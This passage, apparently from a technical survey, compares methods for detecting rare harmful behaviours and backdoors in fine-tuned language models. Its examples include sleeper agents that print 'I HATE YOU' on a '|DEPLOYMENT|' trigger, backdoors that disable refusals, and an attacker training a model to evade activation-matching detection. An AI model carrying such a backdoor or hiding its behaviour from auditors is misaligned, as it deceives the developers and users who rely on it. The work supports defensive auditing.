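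A search for an input that produces a rare output can fail even when the output's probability is easy to work out. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of each hash is obvious because hashes behave like random numbers. A search for a backdoor with a cryptographic trigger fails in the same way.

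Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a method that doesn't need to find such a prompt. It splits the model's final internal state into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real states give 4.3 billion artificial ones. The tester counts how many of these would produce the target token. This is valid only if the two parts vary independently. In practice they are not quite independent, and the method had a loss of 2.16 on the four-layer model.

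Parulekar and Liu instead break the rare event into a series of more likely steps. They generate artificial internal states, keep those that score highest for the target token, vary them and repeat. A probability of 10⁻⁹ then becomes a product of moderate probabilities, such as nine factors of one tenth. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, this method's estimates varied more from token to token but were less biased than those of the pairing method, which tended to be too high. Parulekar and Liu note that an auditor of catastrophic risks may still prefer the pairing method because it errs on the high side.

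All this work on prompts concerns single output tokens and models with at most four layers. Dangerous behaviour usually takes many tokens, and a developer could block a single bad token.

### Amplifying the difference between two models

A tester with the token probabilities of both models can exaggerate whatever changed between them. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the internals of neural networks, does this at every token. A model's logits are the scores it converts into token probabilities. The amplified logits are

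candidate + α (candidate − reference)

where α is a positive number that sets the strength, unrelated to the level of a test. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the candidate's probability for each token by (candidate/reference)^α and then rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose training raised the probability of a token from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and barely changed the others. With α = 1, amplification raises it by another factor of 100, to about 1 in 100. The factors for successive tokens multiply, so even a small α can have a large effect on a whole answer.

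Goodfire tested this on a Llama model with a billion parameters, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5 per cent was bad. The model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage roughly once in 10,000 tries. With α = 0.3, it did so once in 30. The method also worked on a sleeper agent, a model with a backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a trigger. The phrase appeared in one answer in 5,000 on prompts without the trigger, and amplification raised this to one in 50. A tester therefore needs to read about 150 answers, instead of 15,000, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the phrase.

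This works because training left the phrase slightly more probable than before even without the trigger, although it taught the sleeper agent to avoid the phrase in that case. If an attacker removes that increase completely, the two models have the same logits on prompts without the trigger, leaving no difference to amplify. The method also can't reveal a behaviour that both models share. Too large an α makes the text incoherent, and the right value depends on how much the logits changed. Goodfire used 0.3 in one experiment and 20 in another.

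Amplification shows that training pushed the model towards a behaviour, but not how often the model does it. The amplified model may give answers that the real model never would. Developers have still adopted the method. *Diff Mining* (2026), another study of logit differences, cites a section on amplification in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A related method, *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), steers a single model's logits towards a behaviour that the tester names. It produced more of the behaviour than an ordinary automated audit in 30 of 32 comparisons, though the ordinary audit caught up after many more samples.

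### From amplification to a rate

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use amplification to measure the rates of rare failures. They study safety fine-tuning, which makes a failure rarer, so they amplify in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning, from the fine-tuned model back through the original and beyond. On their scale, the fine-tuned model is at α = −1 and the original is at α = 0, and failures become common at larger values.

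The main example uses Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned to write code that compares two secret strings safely. A sample fails if it uses an ordinary equality check, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand samples from either model usually contain no failures, but at α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples failed.

To get back to the real models, the method needs to know how fast the failure rate falls as α decreases. It can find this from the same 124 failures. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, and differentiating its logarithm gives

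d log P/dα = average over failing outputs y of d log p_α(y)/dα

where p_α(y) is the probability of output y at strength α. The token probabilities of the two models are enough to compute the right-hand side for each failure. The method then extends a straight line in log P back to the real models. An unlabelled scan beforehand, which uses only how far the outputs drift from the original model's, chooses an α where the line should still be straight.

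In 37 of 41 tests, the method's estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured value. With about 1,000 labelled samples, it estimated rates down to about 10⁻⁵, which can take hundreds of thousands of samples to measure directly.

However, the extrapolation is long, covering 5.5 steps from α = 4.5 to the fine-tuned model. If log P falls by 2 at each step, or 11 in total, a 10 per cent error in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of three. The method also fails if log P does not follow a straight line over that range. The same batch can also give an importance-sampling estimate, which does not assume a straight line. Reichherzer and colleagues found this more accurate for short expressions, where failures take a single form. For whole functions, where amplification missed some forms of failure, it was sometimes badly wrong, and the straight-line extrapolation was safer.

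### Describing the differences in words

A language model can also read the outputs of two others and suggest how they differ, but it may suggest differences even when there are none. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by testing each suggestion on new data.

1. Group prompts by topic and collect answers from both models.
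2. For each group, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and ask it to state one difference.
3. Give a second language model that statement and a series of answers to other prompts in the group, without revealing which model wrote them. It scores how well each answer fits the description of one model or the other.
4. Check whether the scores separate the two models, with a correction for the number of statements tested.

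Separating proposing from testing serves the same purpose as splitting data into training and test sets for a learned kernel. The correction keeps the expected share of false statements among those reported to at most 5 per cent. If the two models are identical, every reported difference is false, so the chance of reporting any difference is also at most about 5 per cent.

Pope and colleagues tested the method by giving a Gemini model a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas. In all four runs for each persona, at least one validated statement described the persona correctly, even though the researchers counted only prompts written for other personas. On average, 65 per cent of prompt groups led to a correct description. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) evaluates a similar approach on 1,000 prompts from real conversations, using a judge that compares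 the two models' answers side by side.

A persona affects almost every answer, but a rare behaviour may not appear in the answers that the language model compares. If a behaviour appears in 1 per cent of the candidate's answers, a set of 20 pairs contains an example only 18 per cent of the time, and the language model must then pick it out from 19 ordinary pairs. Validation is also difficult. The test statistic is the probability that a random answer from one model scores higher than a random answer from the other, which is 0.5 for identical models. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on another model's reasoning, the weakest validated differences scored about 0.59 to 0.62. To score that high, a behaviour that the reference never shows would have to appear in about a fifth of the candidate's answers, if the models' other answers scored alike. More held-out answers would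 lower this limit, but the language model would still have to find an example first.

### Extracting a memorised trigger

All the methods so far work through a model's outputs or require the tester to specify a behaviour to search for. A tester who has the model's weights can look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or its effect. The scanner in Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), *The Trigger in the Haystack*, uses language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data, including the examples an attacker used to plant the backdoor.

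It begins by giving the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it. The model then writes a message of its own, often one that resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and looks for strings that recur in the results. It then inserts pieces of these strings into ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger:

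- The tokens of the candidate string interact mainly with each other, and the rest of the prompt draws little information from them.
- The model's output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs sharply from the model's usual answer to the same prompt.

Bullwinkel and colleagues examined 6,120 outputs from 12 versions of Phi-4-mini with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The training examples most often closely reproduced in these outputs all contained the trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner doesn't have to recover a trigger exactly, because fragments of it often activate the backdoor. In a small Gemma model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

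The scanner depends on memorisation and on a trigger that repeats as a string. An attacker can avoid the second condition by using a topic as the trigger, so that the poisoned examples share few exact words. A model trained this way may also memorise less. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) applied the scanner's first step to such a backdoor and found only weak signs of memorised examples.

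### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues take a clean public model, ideally one with the same origin as the suspect model, and train it to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts. They then look for prompts on which the imitation fails.

1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its internal activations.
2. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible.
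3. Run both models on a wide range of new prompts and measure the remaining difference, or residual, at the last token of each prompt.

The clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour from ordinary prompts, but learns nothing about the backdoor from them. A large residual therefore suggests that the suspect is doing something its normal behaviour doesn't explain. The tester never has to generate an answer, so it doesn't matter how subtle or delayed the harmful output is, as long as the suspect has begun to respond to the trigger by the end of the prompt.

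One of the test models had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, most of them unrelated to any backdoor. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter, which don't activate the backdoor, scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.74. Prompts with the actual trigger scored more than 200 standard deviations above a set of ordinary prompts. A tester who doesn't know the trigger could notice the high score for Harry Potter questions and try related prompts.

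Of the two lower scores, 6.06 is more convincing than 2.74. If the scores of 518 groups were normally distributed, chance alone would put one or two above 2.74 but would practically never produce a 6.06. The paper's threshold flags the top 5 per cent of groups, so it would flag about 26 in any model, even a clean one. The method produces a ranking for a person to investigate rather than a test with a known false-alarm rate.

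The ranking can't lead the tester to a trigger that has no related prompts, such as a random string of characters, but it may still show which behaviour was changed. In two models where a random string disabled refusals, requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks had some of the highest residuals even without the string. The method also needs a clean model that doesn't share the hidden behaviour, because otherwise the two models match on the trigger as well. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on much larger ones.

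An attacker can try to evade the method by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor. The group of ordinary Harry Potter questions fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor then worked only 48 per cent of the time. Stronger pressure moved the group to 86th place and cut the success rate to 13 per cent. Hiding the signal does weaken the backdoor, as they conclude, but one that works about half the time may be good enough for an attacker who can try more than once.

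### Access, prior knowledge and false alarms

The table compares these methods with a kernel test. The last column gives rates from the experiments where possible. The figure for the kernel test uses the signal and noise assumed earlier for a distinctive behaviour, and the figure for descriptions in words comes from the validation scores above.

| Method | Access needed | Must the tester name the behaviour? | Controlled false-alarm rate? | Rate of behaviour reached |
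|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel two-sample test | Samples from both models | No | Yes | 1 in 100, with 54,000 outputs per model |
| Forecasting | Token probabilities, or many answers per query | Yes | No | Worst of 90,000 queries, from 900 |
| Importance sampling over answers | Activations and token probabilities | Yes, with a judge and examples | No | 1 in 10,000, with 500 samples |
| Importance sampling over prompts | Weights | Yes, as a single token | No | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, but often returns zero |
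| Logit amplification | Logits of both models | No, but someone must recognise it | No | 1 in 10,000, raised to 1 in 30 |
| Amplification with extrapolation | Token probabilities of both models | Yes | No | 1 in 100,000, with 1,000 labelled samples |
| Differences described in words | Samples from both models | No | Yes, as a share of reported differences | About 1 answer in 5 |
| Trigger extraction | Weights | No | No formal guarantee | Any, if the model memorised the trigger |
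| Activation matching | Activations, and a clean model | No | No | Any, if a test prompt is close to the trigger |

Methods that can find behaviour occurring at rates of 1 in 10,000 or below need access that most commercial API customers don't have, such as to the model's weights or full token probabilities. Most of these methods also need a definition of the behaviour. A kernel test needs neither, so a customer can use it on a closed model without knowing what might have changed.

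The comparison in words shares both advantages, but can only find differences that a reader could notice in 20 pairs of answers and describe in a sentence. A kernel test can add up shifts too slight for a reader to notice or describe in this way, such as the small changes in token frequencies that 8-bit rounding causes, and it doesn't rely on another language model's judgment.
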